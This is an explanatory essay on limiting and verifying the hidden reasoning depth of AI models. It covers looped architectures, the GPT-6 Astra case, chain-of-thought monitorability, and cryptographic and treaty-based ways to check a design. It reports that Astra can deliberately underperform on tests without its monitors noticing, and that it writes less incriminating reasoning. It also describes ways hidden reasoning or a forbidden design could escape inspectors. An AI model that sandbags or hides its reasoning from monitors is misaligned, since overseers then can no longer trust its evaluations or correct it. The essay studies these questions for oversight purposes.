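A ban on loops would be easy to evade. A programmer can replace a loop with a longer stack of layers, so that 22 layers run twice become 44 layers run once, with the second 22 copied from the first. The new model has no loop but computes the same thing. Redwood Research points out that the reverse is also possible, since someone could replace a 120-layer model with two passes through 60 layers without making it any deeper. A limit on depth would treat both versions alike, but it would also leave no clear line between a suspicious looped model and an ordinary large one.

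The number of loops can vary too. The Universal Transformer, a 2018 design, learns when to stop, so some tokens go through more passes than others. Redwood thinks the greatest depth a model reaches in use is the most important figure to track. The limit a verifier checks is then a setting that somebody could raise after the inspection. The essay on dead-end designs mentions a similar worry from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that someone will take an approved system and simply remove "the limits in the for loops".

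A more technical loophole involves the cache, where a transformer stores each layer's results for earlier tokens. Normally each pass through a loop has its own cache. If the passes share one, the first pass on a new token may be able to read the last pass's results for the previous token. Information would then flow from later passes back to earlier ones without becoming text, and the unreadable path could grow with every token. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post from September 2026, warns that capping the loops per token might not limit depth over a whole answer in such a model. Developers have a motive to share caches because it saves memory. Nanbeige's team tested a shared cache, which halved the memory needed but made the model worse, and released the version with separate caches. An inspector would have to check how the cache works as well as count the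 loops.

The measure overstates the depth of some models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a process that repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers, twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200, which is more than the entire depth of the ordinary transformer in the table. Sheffield and colleagues concede that this is a flaw in their measure, because rescaling 16 numbers without using any learned weights can't hide dangerous reasoning. They suggest that a company could justify an exception by disclosing how little computation the steps involve. That might satisfy a friendly regulator, but treaty partners would need to agree in advance on who grants exceptions.

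Kimi-K3 is a harder case. Like the older Mamba design, it passes a running summary from token to token. A ban on feeding a model's internal state back into itself would cover such models if taken literally. But the updates to the summary are simple enough that a computer could calculate many in parallel, so they add only moderately to the model's depth. Sheffield and colleagues find Kimi-K3's extra depth somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

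A rule also has to define where one model ends and the next begins. If a model saves its memories as lists of numbers and reads them back later, the unreadable path can continue from one conversation to the next, and Brown-Cohen and his co-authors found that the architecture alone then sets no upper bound on depth. Redwood would count the longest chain of such memories. When groups of models exchange hidden numbers instead of messages, their cooperation can become much harder to follow with little increase in depth. For these groups, Redwood suggests also reporting the largest amount of computation, in FLOP, that happens without passing through readable text.

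### When the design stays the same

A model's reasoning can become unreadable without any change to the model's design. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers, whether or not people can follow its reasoning. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* quotes an example: "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A model that wrote pages of this would have the same opaque serial depth as one that wrote clear English.

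Redwood Research accepts this deliberately. If the rule required clear English, companies would have a reason to train the chain of thought to look clean, which might make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. They also couldn't know before training whether the finished model would comply. Redwood considered requiring that a model still work when another program rewords its reasoning, which would remove any message encoded in the choice of words. But this test also requires a trained model, and current models may not pass a strict version of it.

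The opposite trick is to disguise hidden reasoning as text. To test its own definition, Redwood imagined a developer who trains a translator to turn a model's internal numbers into long passages of text and back again. The developer then runs the model many times, with the translator between steps. Every step produces text, but if the passages are long enough to preserve all the numbers, the system is effectively the same as Coconut. Redwood doesn't count this text as readable, because the developer trained the translator to encode hidden states in it.

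The code that runs the finished model might not show whether it complies, because Redwood's definition depends on how the model learned to use its tokens. The verifier therefore needs the training history too. Even then, an ordinary transformer trained on the outputs of a latent-reasoning model could learn some of its bad behaviours, such as hiding messages in its text, while its own depth stayed low. Redwood asks companies to disclose such training but does not count it towards depth.

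A definition that ignored training would be easier to check. Redwood discusses one that would only limit how many bits a model can pass back to its first layer at a time. An inspector might apply it by reading the code, though it would need extra rules to stop a developer from passing extra information through a cache. But the limit is meant to keep reasoning readable, and it would still allow "abstract chain of thought", in which a model reasons in invented tokens that mean nothing to people. Redwood's own definition treats that as opaque.

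### How precise the definition needs to be

Participants in the thread on banning neuralese disagree about whether anyone could write such a rule. One considers the idea too vague to enforce consistently as a binding rule. Another distinguishes text that drifts away from English during training from designs that allow an unlimited depth of unreadable computation, and thinks the second problem can be defined precisely in mathematics. Work at Google DeepMind and Redwood mostly supports this participant's view. Their measure can't determine whether a model's text makes sense, but it can distinguish between designs.

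It also has practical advantages. Google DeepMind's free calculator needs a model's design but not its trained weights, and takes a few seconds, while a careful calculation by hand can take hours. The result, together with the planned training method and settings, lets a regulator decide before a training run starts.

The exact figure depends on the counting method. For Google's small open model Gemma 3 1B, the calculator gives a depth of 5,728, while Brown-Cohen and his co-authors got 4,490 by hand. Sheffield and colleagues got 1,954 by allowing more work in each step and combining operations more aggressively. Their short formula gives a similar figure, 1,976.

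The highest of these figures is 2.9 times the lowest for the same model, a larger gap than the factor of 2.2 between the ordinary and looped transformers in the table. Two inspectors with different counting methods could therefore disagree about which of the two was deeper. But neither could mistake the latent-reasoning model for an ordinary one, because it is a thousand times as deep. A treaty could ban Coconut-style reasoning over long stretches without settling every detail of how to measure depth, but to limit looping it would have to specify the counting method almost as carefully as the limit itself.

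FLOP caps also need conventions like these, for example on numerical precision, because an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. A depth limit requires agreement on more of them, including some about the model's training history.

Redwood Research suggests getting around part of the problem by having companies report a model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, with both calculated by the same method. Much of the difference between methods should then cancel out, and companies would not need to publish their designs. OpenAI's chief scientist has made a similar comparison, saying that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But GPT-4 is also closed, so outsiders can't calculate its depth.

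## What can outsiders learn about the architecture of a closed model?

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case for what outsiders can find out about a model when they can't calculate its depth. Customers send text to OpenAI's service and get text back, but never see the code or the weights. Most of what the public knows about the design dates from the first three days of September 2026.

### A leak, a reply and a system card

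On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's Astra model but would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim's (2026) *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* says the claim came from one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development", who said that OpenAI was using recurrent depth, another name for looping layers.

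OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X about four hours later that the depth of computation in Astra was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra used loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to the post. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later, and that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. The researchers' statement comes close to confirming the leak.

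OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. The section on data and training covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but does not mention layers, loops or depth. The change log lists six revisions up to 29 September, including a corrected medical test and appendices on other products, and none concerns the architecture.

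| Claim about Astra | Who made it | Could outsiders confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| It runs some layers more than once | One anonymous source | No, though OpenAI hasn't denied it |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | No, because both models are closed |
| Its chain of thought is harder to monitor than Sol's | OpenAI, from its own tests | Partly |
| It can solve harder problems without written reasoning | OpenAI and several outside testers | Yes, roughly |
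| The architecture made it harder to monitor | Some outside critics; OpenAI disagrees | No |

Pachocki's statement allows a wide range of designs. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, points out that OpenAI could also have doubled the depth by adding ordinary layers, with no loops. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, a number the blog Astral Codex Ten uses for illustration, "within a factor of two" would cover 60 to 240 layers.

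Another problem is that the statement would be just as true of a model whose number of loops OpenAI could raise but had set low for now. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, raised this problem and asked whether OpenAI could get a better model by raising the number of loops with little or no extra training. The research model that The Information compared with Astra can run up to 64 loops, more than it usually ran in training. Pachocki didn't say in his post whether Astra could do something similar.

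### Why Astra is harder to monitor

The Information's report said that the technique obscures some or all of the model's reasoning. Raschka suspects that the journalist misunderstood looping or was describing some other technique. Looping doesn't by itself stop a model from writing a chain of thought. Raschka still thinks it "highly likely" that Astra uses loops, though he doubts they explain much of its success.

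OpenAI's staff also say that the architecture isn't to blame. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at the company, attributes the decline to greater intelligence. Korbak was the first author of the 2025 joint paper on chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki and researchers from Redwood, where Greenblatt works, were also authors (TNW, 2026). In it, Korbak and colleagues urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability. Fourteen months later, people from OpenAI and Redwood were arguing about whether OpenAI had done so, and only OpenAI's staff could see the design.

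*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the case, argues that the decline is too large for greater intelligence alone to explain. When OpenAI told models how to write their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI's research in March had found that reinforcement learning reduces this kind of control, but Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning. The commentary suggests possible causes other than loops, such as OpenAI accidentally rewarding certain kinds of reasoning or training on more text about how companies monitor their models.

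Sheffield and colleagues call the cause "unclear" but say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. That seems to be the most anyone outside OpenAI can say. To find out what the loops did, a researcher would want to compare Astra with an otherwise identical model without loops. OpenAI could train two small models that differ only in this way, but outsiders have only Sol and Astra, which may differ in many other ways.

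### Taking away the scratch paper

A model with more hidden depth should be able to solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, and a paying customer can test this without seeing the code. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measure this ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that a model gets right half the time when it must answer without a chain of thought. This time horizon had doubled roughly every year before Astra.

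Astra far exceeded that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts its time horizon without written reasoning at between 8 minutes and an hour, compared with 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, the score without written reasoning rose from 1% to 55%. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* also found Astra much better than Sol at questions that require several steps. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's view that Astra seems to solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head".

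The time horizon is much less certain. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so those ten were too easy to show where it starts to fail. A direct calculation from the short-answer tests gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The testers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all ten. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that were too easy gave 9 minutes instead. One critic replied that Astra might well succeed on some tasks of two to four hours, and that the data support only a figure "somewhere north of 8 minutes".

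The human times can also be unreliable. For an earlier maths version of the test, Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* used another AI model to estimate how long people would take.

These results are weak evidence of Astra's depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from open models that 1.3 times as many layers will double the time horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about 6.2, taking GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to 19, the same as the estimate for Astra. But Astra's 19 minutes depends on ten benchmarks that don't exist, the researchers who estimated the 1.3 figure aren't very confident in it, and loops probably help less than new layers. GPT-5.5's depth is also secret. A larger or better-trained model with the same depth as GPT-5.5 might have done just as well.

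Results can also change while the architecture stays the same. When the testers added a meaningless list of numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, Astra's score on competition maths rose from 77% to about 89%.

These tests also require some trust in the developer. The testers recorded no hidden reasoning tokens in any of 71,000 answers, but OpenAI hides the chain of thought, so they presumably relied on OpenAI's token counts. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra with reasoning switched off, a mode that OpenAI doesn't offer to the public. The institute had limited time, couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and warned that some of the maths problems might have been in the training data.

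A developer that wanted to hide a forbidden design could also make the model do badly when tested without written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra can deliberately underperform on tests when told to, without its monitors detecting it. A low score therefore doesn't show that the design is allowed, though a high score without written reasoning is still a reason to investigate.

*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) describes a way to extract the chains of thought that companies hide from customers. Astra's chains of thought were the shortest and least repetitive of the models compared, and often skipped routine steps. Raschka warns against taking this as a sign of loops, because stronger models tend to need fewer words. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger Sol for similar results, yet few people would call Sol much less interpretable. The full-bandwidth transformer,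 which passes hidden numbers from token to token, did produce shorter reasoning in an experiment, but the effect disappeared after further training.

Asking Astra about its own design is even less useful. In *Another Blueprint In The Wall* (2026), Astra said it couldn't inspect its implementation, then proposed a hypothetical model with four recurrent blocks and up to 32 rounds. This resembles the research model mentioned in the leak, which has four repeated blocks and trained on about 32 loops, so Astra could have produced the same answer from published papers.

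### Speed, price and published papers

A customer who times Astra's replies is unlikely to detect loops, because a looped model does about as much computation for each token as an ordinary model of the same depth. The speed of the replies also depends on which chips the company uses and how many customers share them.

Outsiders can learn even less from the price, since a company can keep any savings from looping as profit. It is also unclear how large the savings should be. Kahn reports that in some studies looped models used 50 to 90% less computing power for the same performance. A September 2026 study that Raschka describes made a closer comparison, matching the models' size, memory and computation per token, and estimated that looping saves about 7 to 18% of the training compute. An outsider would struggle to spot a saving that small in OpenAI's prices.

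A model's behaviour has prompted similar rumours before. According to a comment on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, people speculated in April and May that Anthropic's Mythos was a looped transformer, partly because it had suddenly improved on one kind of test. In September, the commenter was still asking whether anyone had confirmed or refuted this.

Published research can at least show which designs are practical. Loopie, the largest looped model the post mentions, has 20 billion weights and uses two loops, while the smaller Ouro uses four. The post suggests that Astra has three or four, which is plausible, but this is a guess based on Pachocki's remark and on much smaller models. OpenAI may have found a way to make more loops worthwhile at a larger scale.

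### What employees could tell an auditor

The most specific information about Astra's design came from a leak. An insider can describe loops that no outside test could identify, and may do so long before the company publishes anything. But this leak appeared only two days before the release, after OpenAI had trained the model, so it came too late for a rule that regulators are supposed to apply before training starts.

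Redwood Research proposed on 10 September that outsiders question employees regularly instead of waiting for a leak. Each company would use a published method to calculate the opaque serial depth of its most capable models, including internal ones. It would apply the same method to open models, so anyone could check that part of the work. An independent evaluator would then verify the company's figures and publish a rough distribution of depths, ideally including those of the deepest model in significant use and the models that staff use most.

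Redwood Research says that interviews with employees, and a way for them to report false statements to the evaluator, "could be sufficient" without the evaluator seeing the architecture. A company might agree to this because it would reveal much less than a code review.

Besides depth, Redwood's proposal would have companies compare how fast their models improve with and without a chain of thought, because a disproportionate gain without one could indicate more hidden reasoning. Outside experts would see the full results of tests in which the company tries to make a model evade its monitors, and would run their own experiments. Companies would also disclose roughly how many researchers and how much research compute they devote to designs that could hide reasoning.

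Outsiders already review some AI companies' reports. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines an OpenAI post about a training mistake and mostly agrees with the company's analysis. It also mentions that the evaluation group METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. These reviews help check a company's reasoning, but a reviewer who starts from the company's own account may not learn what the company left out.

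### Would that satisfy a distrustful verifier?

Redwood's proposal would probably have settled much of the argument over Astra. An evaluator could have asked several engineers whether the model uses loops, how many it ran in training and whether anyone could raise that number. To mislead the evaluator, OpenAI would have needed all of them to tell the same lie, and any colleague who knew the truth could have reported it.

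Whether that works depends on how many people know the truth and how freely they can speak. Suppose 50 employees know about a forbidden design and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is then about 64%. If the company tells only ten people, the chance falls to 18%. If all 50 know, but the threat of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, it falls to 5%. These figures are invented, and real employees influence each other, but a government running a secret project could reduce both the number of people who know and the chance that each reports it. It could also choose who attends the interviews.

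Redwood's proposal is unlikely to satisfy a rival state. Redwood designed it to inform scientists and the public, which takes less proof than a treaty does. An evaluator who hasn't seen the code has only the testimony of the inspected party's employees, and can't give the rival anything to recalculate. Even honest engineers may not know that another team is building a model, or that the number of loops will change after the interview.

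Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, compares the argument over Astra to people debating a listed company's finances on social media when they could read its audited accounts. He wants independent experts to examine AI companies' architectural decisions under a legal mandate. A financial auditor can check a company's claims by asking its bank for the balance, but interviews about Astra can't be checked this way because nobody outside OpenAI holds a separate record of how many times the model runs its layers.

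### What outsiders knew about the hardware

Other organisations hold records of OpenAI's data centres. Epoch AI has six figures for the power of each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and the highest is only about 1.4 times the lowest. By contrast, only one source describes Astra's depth, and its statement allows a fourfold range around a number that is also secret.

Raschka reports that Nvidia's chief executive said OpenAI was training Astra on about 100,000 Grace Blackwell processors. That is also a company's claim, but a false one would be harder to sustain. Epoch AI's method gives roughly 1,220 watts per H100, so 100,000 H100s would need about 122 MW, and Blackwell chips use more. That much power requires a building about the size of one at Abilene, with cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph and an electricity supply that a utility can measure. But the building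 would have looked the same if OpenAI had run the same layers twice as many times on those chips.

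## Can a developer prove its architecture without giving away its secrets?

To find out how often a model runs its layers, a verifier has to look inside the company, and the company has a good reason to refuse. Counting the chips in a data centre doesn't give an inspector the chips, but an inspector who learns that a rival runs 60 of its model's 100 layers three times can pass that idea on in one sentence. Harack and colleagues think algorithm code, which includes the architecture, may be the most sensitive thing a developer would have to declare, because it contains so many of the developer's discoveries.

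This problem has come up in arms control before. Harack and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because inspectors would have had to examine civilian biotechnology companies and might have learned their trade secrets.

Even yes-or-no answers can give a design away. If a verifier is allowed to ask whether the code uses a certain technique, each answer reveals something about how the developer builds its models, and twenty well-chosen questions could pick out one design from about a million. How much an answer reveals depends on the rule. Confirming an opaque serial depth below 100,000 gives away almost nothing, since Sheffield and colleagues found no open reasoning model above 17,000. Confirming a depth below 20,000 would reveal that the developer does little or no looping.

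The developer therefore has to prove that its design obeys the rule and that its chips are running that design, while revealing as little else as possible.

### Showing the code to an inspector

The simplest method is to let an inspector read the code in a secure room and leave without notes. This needs no new technology, and Google DeepMind's calculator can work out the depth in seconds. The drawback is that the developer must disclose its code to the inspector. Harack and colleagues regard a person reading algorithm code as a substantial security problem and advise states to allow it sparingly. They have little concern about inspectors walking through a data centre, who would see little more than the building, the hardware and the cables.

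In nuclear inspections, the host can cover the sensitive parts of a weapon with a shroud. It is difficult for an AI developer to do the same under a depth limit, because calculating depth requires the number of layers, their size and how often they repeat, which are the details the developer wants to hide.

An AI could instead review the developer's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only whether something broke the rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) ranks AI-assisted code review first among the ways to monitor declared AI developers. Outsiders would still need proof that the review took place every time, and that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI or built it to ignore violations.

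The two sides also have to agree on the reviewing software. A developer that can read the verifier's program in advance can write code to get past it, but otherwise it has to give a rival's software access to its secrets without having inspected it. Harack and colleagues expect each side to propose tests and the other to refuse some of them, and they don't know where this would end.

A review of the code also can't show what the chips are running. The developer could show the inspector one file and run another, or change the number of loops the next day.

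### Sealing the code in advance

A cryptographic commitment makes it harder for the developer to swap the code. The developer gives the verifier a hash of its code, the same kind of fingerprint that chips would store in Shavit's design. If the developer later reveals the code, the verifier hashes it again, and a change of even one character would produce a different hash. The developer should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, because otherwise a rival could hash its own guesses about the design and look for a match.

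Commitments are a mature technology that takes very little computer time, and the same kind of mathematics already protects the internet. Harack and colleagues suggest using several hash functions at once in case someone breaks one of them. But a commitment proves only that a file existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since, not that the design it describes is permitted.

The developer can also reveal one part of a sealed file. To allow this, it builds a Merkle tree by dividing the file into pieces, hashing each piece, then hashing the results in pairs until a single fingerprint is left. With a million pieces, the developer can reveal any one of them and prove that it belongs to the original by supplying about 20 other hashes. It could show the lines that set the number of loops and keep the rest sealed, though the inspector couldn't be sure that no other line overrode them.

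A developer could also wait to reveal its architecture until the secret has lost its value. Harack and colleagues describe an escrow in which developers commit to their algorithms now and publish them a few years later, perhaps once open models have caught up. The commitment guarantees that the published code is the code the developer originally committed to. This would deter a company that cares about its reputation, but a treaty partner would learn of a violation years too late. Harack and colleagues mention that developers of the largest models could have to reveal their algorithms sooner, even before training ends, but the secret is worth the most then.

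### Proving a calculation without showing it

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For AI models, the statement is usually that a certain answer came from running a certain model on a certain question. The developer first commits to the weights. It then translates the model's calculation into a very large set of equations, with the weights and intermediate results as hidden numbers, and produces a short proof that all the equations hold. If the cryptography is sound, nobody can produce a valid proof for a wrong answer.

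*NanoZK* (2026) does this one layer at a time. Every layer's proof refers to the same public fingerprint of the weights, so a provider can't quietly switch to a different model or a compressed version of the declared one.

Checking a proof typically takes less than a second, according to *TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025). Producing one typically takes a thousand times as much computation as the original calculation, or more, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). That paper cites an earlier system, zkLLM, which needed around 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with up to 13 billion weights. At a thousandfold overhead, proving one answer in every thousand takes as much computation as producing all of the answers.

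But a verifier doesn't need a proof for every answer. Suppose a developer secretly uses a forbidden model for 1% of its answers. If the verifier picks 300 answers at random and asks for proofs, there is a 95% chance that at least one comes from the forbidden model. At 15 minutes each, 300 proofs would take 75 hours. That is feasible, though proofs for frontier models would take longer because those models have far more than 13 billion weights. The developer would also have to commit to a complete list of its answers before the verifier chose any, but it could leave the forbidden model's answers off.

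Researchers are reducing the memory and time these proofs need. Maheri and colleagues report cutting memory by 67% and proving time by 46%, with a loss of about 1% in accuracy, although their introduction swaps the two figures. They tested the method on image classifiers, not language models. Part of the saving comes from deleting weights that matter little. The proof then covers the smaller model, so the developer would have to use that model for its customers too.

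*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a system that its developers say can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. It uses a shortcut for multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a language model does. Multiplying a table of 1,000 by 10,000 numbers by one of 10,000 by 10,000 takes 100 billion small multiplications. With the shortcut, the number of equations to prove grows with the size of the two tables, about 110 million entries, not the number of multiplications. The size of the proof and the time to check it also stay constant however large the model is. This helps the verifier, but doesn't show how long the developer would need to prove one answer from a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

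Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the overhead by forgoing complete proofs. The developer commits to every intermediate number in a calculation. The verifier then picks a number in the output and traces a random path back to the input, checking at each step that the number follows from the committed weights and the numbers before it. This takes milliseconds. In tests on an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, the method caught every attempt to substitute a model that behaved very differently.

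This method has two drawbacks for checking architecture. The developer has to reveal the numbers along the path, so the method isn't zero-knowledge, and anyone who follows a path through every layer learns a good deal about how the layers connect. The basic guarantee also covers only models that behave substantially differently from the declared one. A developer might train a model with a forbidden design to closely imitate a permitted one, and nobody has shown that the method would catch it.

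### Hiding the design as well as the weights

Most work on these proofs is meant for customers who want to know they are getting the model they paid for. The customer may know the design, and the provider wants to protect the weights. Maheri and colleagues treat the architecture as public, "as in prior works", and justify this by the trend towards open-source models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a newer system for proofs about training, also treats the architecture as public. Its auditor learns one result and nothing about the weights, but rebuilds the architecture for itself.

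*zkLLMPoT* hides the weights so well that even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't work them out from the commitment. The guarantee that the developer can't change the weights later is slightly weaker, because it depends on a mathematical problem that nobody is known to be able to solve in a reasonable time. These protections don't cover the model's design.

If a developer is willing to publish its architecture, existing proofs are well suited to checking it. The equations follow the structure of the model, so a valid proof shows that an answer came from, say, 100 layers run once each. A company like OpenAI, which has not published Astra's architecture, would need a proof that conceals the equations too. That would take several additions:

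- The developer commits to the code that defines the architecture, as well as to the weights.
- It proves that the committed code has an opaque serial depth below the limit. This should be the easy part, because calculating the depth takes so little work.
- It proves that the answer came from running the committed code. The equations can't follow the design any more, since anyone could read the design from them. They have to be general enough to describe any permitted model, with the real design as one more hidden input.
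- It pads the proof so that its length and the time it takes don't reveal the size of the model.

The last two would take a lot of computation. The ordinary transformer has a depth of 9,300. If the limit were 100,000 and the developer padded the proof with dummy layers until it looked like the deepest permitted model, there would be almost eleven times as much to prove. With a thousandfold overhead, the proof would take about 11,000 times as much computation as the original calculation, and using more general equations would add to that. Neither Maheri and colleagues nor *zkLLMPoT* attempts this, so the figure for a frontier model is a guess.

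A proof about one answer also can't show that a model meets every part of an architectural rule. Redwood Research's definition of opaque serial depth depends on how the model learned to use its tokens, for example whether it first learned them from material that people can understand. *zkLLMPoT* keeps the training data hidden along with the weights. The developer would need another proof about that data, and someone would have to define "material that people can understand" in equations.

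Harack and colleagues write that major advances in zero-knowledge proofs could "completely upend" what states can verify. They want the research to continue, but neither of their two main proposals depends on it.

### A data centre that neither side controls

Both proposals instead use a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement would build, maintain and guard together. It would accept code and data but release only verdicts. Shavit's plan for checking training records, described earlier, also needs a small cluster of this kind.

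To make architecture checkable, the developer's own data centre could produce a stream of commitments, or digital fingerprints, of the code, weights, questions and answers as it runs its models. Either the AI chips create these fingerprints themselves, using Confidential Computing, or separate devices on the network create them from the traffic. The verifier then picks some of the work at random, and the developer sends the matching code and data in encrypted form to the neutral data centre. The machines there confirm that the code and data match the fingerprints, then run the same work again. If the answers agree, the declared code did produce them. The machines then calculate the depth and report only whether it is below the limit.

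This proves that the design complies and that the chips ran it, without publishing the architecture. It also takes far less computing than a zero-knowledge proof. Running 300 answers again takes about as much computing as producing them did, while proving them at a thousandfold overhead takes as much as producing 300,000.

As in Shavit's plan, the verifier has to tolerate small differences between two runs, and a cheater could try to exploit that tolerance. Anchuri and colleagues have a protocol for larger disagreements, in which two computers run the same calculation, at least one of them correctly. The protocol compares their results halfway through, then halfway through the half where they first diverge, and so on. In a calculation of a trillion steps, about 40 comparisons would find the first step on which they disagree.

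The building is the difficult part, because both sides have to trust the chips inside it. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect one fully without destroying it. Destroying one chip also wouldn't show that the next is the same, and a single altered chip could leak the secrets the building is meant to protect. The two sides could make simpler chips together, but those would be slower. They would also have to monitor the site constantly, with cameras and sensors for power, sound and radio signals, and ensure that the monitoring equipment couldn't be used to spy.

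The verifier's tests can also be used to spy. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test of whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which would reveal a weakness in the other side's defences. Each side would therefore need to check the other's tests before letting them run. A depth calculation is less of a problem because both sides could publish the program that performs it and agree on it in advance.

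Nobody has built such a facility. Harack and colleagues think the devices on the network might take as little as several months of focused work, but write that it is "not yet fully clear" whether the data centre is possible or how long it would take. Baker and colleagues also list small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things that still need building. In June 2026, MIRI published *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that proposes equipment that rival states could quickly fit to existing data centres. One of its stated aims is to find out where researchers in the field disagree.

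### The model that nobody declared

Even if the neutral data centre works perfectly and confirms that a company's declared model has no forbidden loop, the company could still have another model that it never mentioned. No proof about the declared model can rule this out, and it is much harder to show that a second model doesn't exist than to show that it does.

A rule that covers only the model a company sells avoids most of this problem. The verifier can pose as a customer, collect answers and demand proofs for them without knowing how many chips the company owns. To check models used internally, the verifier has to account for all of the company's computing. Under a treaty, it has to account for every large stock of chips in the country.

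The verifier's main advantage is that computing power is finite. Harack and colleagues point out that the more of it a state can account for, the smaller any hidden activity must be. Accounting for computing power works better against large projects than small ones. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, accounting for 95% of the computing leaves the equivalent of 5,000 chips unaccounted for. If one copy of a finished model takes 50 chips, those 5,000 could run a hundred copies of a forbidden model all year. Accounting for 99.9% would still leave enough for two copies.

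For a treaty, checking architecture therefore depends almost entirely on checking compute first. A proof about any particular design is of little use until the verifier has the chip registry, can search for hidden data centres, and has accounts of what declared chips are doing.

The existing proposals don't cover all architecture research. Baker and colleagues include only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so that verifiers don't have to intrude on smaller projects. That limit makes sense for rules about frontier training, but a team could develop a new architecture without reaching that scale.

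### Eight chips and a new idea

Scher's paper deals with that problem most directly. It covers how governments could enforce the draft treaty's restrictions on AI research, but not which research should be restricted. It lists 28 possible methods, though a few prevent violations instead of detecting them. Scher presented it at a workshop in 2026, and MIRI calls it early work.

The most discouraging evidence comes from a 2025 study by Barnett, which Scher cites. Barnett estimated how much computing was needed to develop the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation can do that much computation in less than four days. Both figures are below the draft treaty's monitoring thresholds, so its compute limits alone would not have stopped that work. Scher knows of no method that could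 reliably find all clusters of this size.

But a design that works on eight chips may fail in a large model. Scher cites engineers who report that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. Scher also cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefit of several important innovations changes with scale. Anyone who invents a forbidden design in secret will therefore want to test it on a big cluster, and most big clusters would be monitored.

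This is why Scher puts reviewing the code of training runs first among the methods for declared chips. Inspectors, or an automated system, would check that every run on a monitored cluster uses only methods that are already known or have no bearing on frontier AI. The review couldn't stop the small experiment, but it could keep developers from using the result in the largest data centres. To enforce a ban on opaque recurrence, reviewers could look for a measurable property. A ban on research that brings superintelligence closer is much harder to apply, because reviewers would have to recognise a dangerous idea that nobody has seen before.

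Scher divides the 28 methods into four groups and ranks them within each group. The table shows the highest-ranked method in each.

| What the methods address | Number | Ranked first by Scher | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Someone who knows has to come forward |
| Declared AI developers | 12 | AI-assisted code review | Hard to show that every review took place and was done well |
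| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training code for new methods | Doesn't cover hidden chips |
| Spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Preventing AIs that can do AI research | Nobody can yet set an upper limit on what a model can do |

The ranking informally weighs how well each method would work against the privacy lost and the research and effort needed. It does not estimate financial costs. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work would be straightforward to set up. It would also be straightforward to collect written statements from five or more employees in different divisions that no forbidden research is under way, though Scher expects these to be useless against a highly competent adversary. Most checks on what chips are doing need substantial research first.

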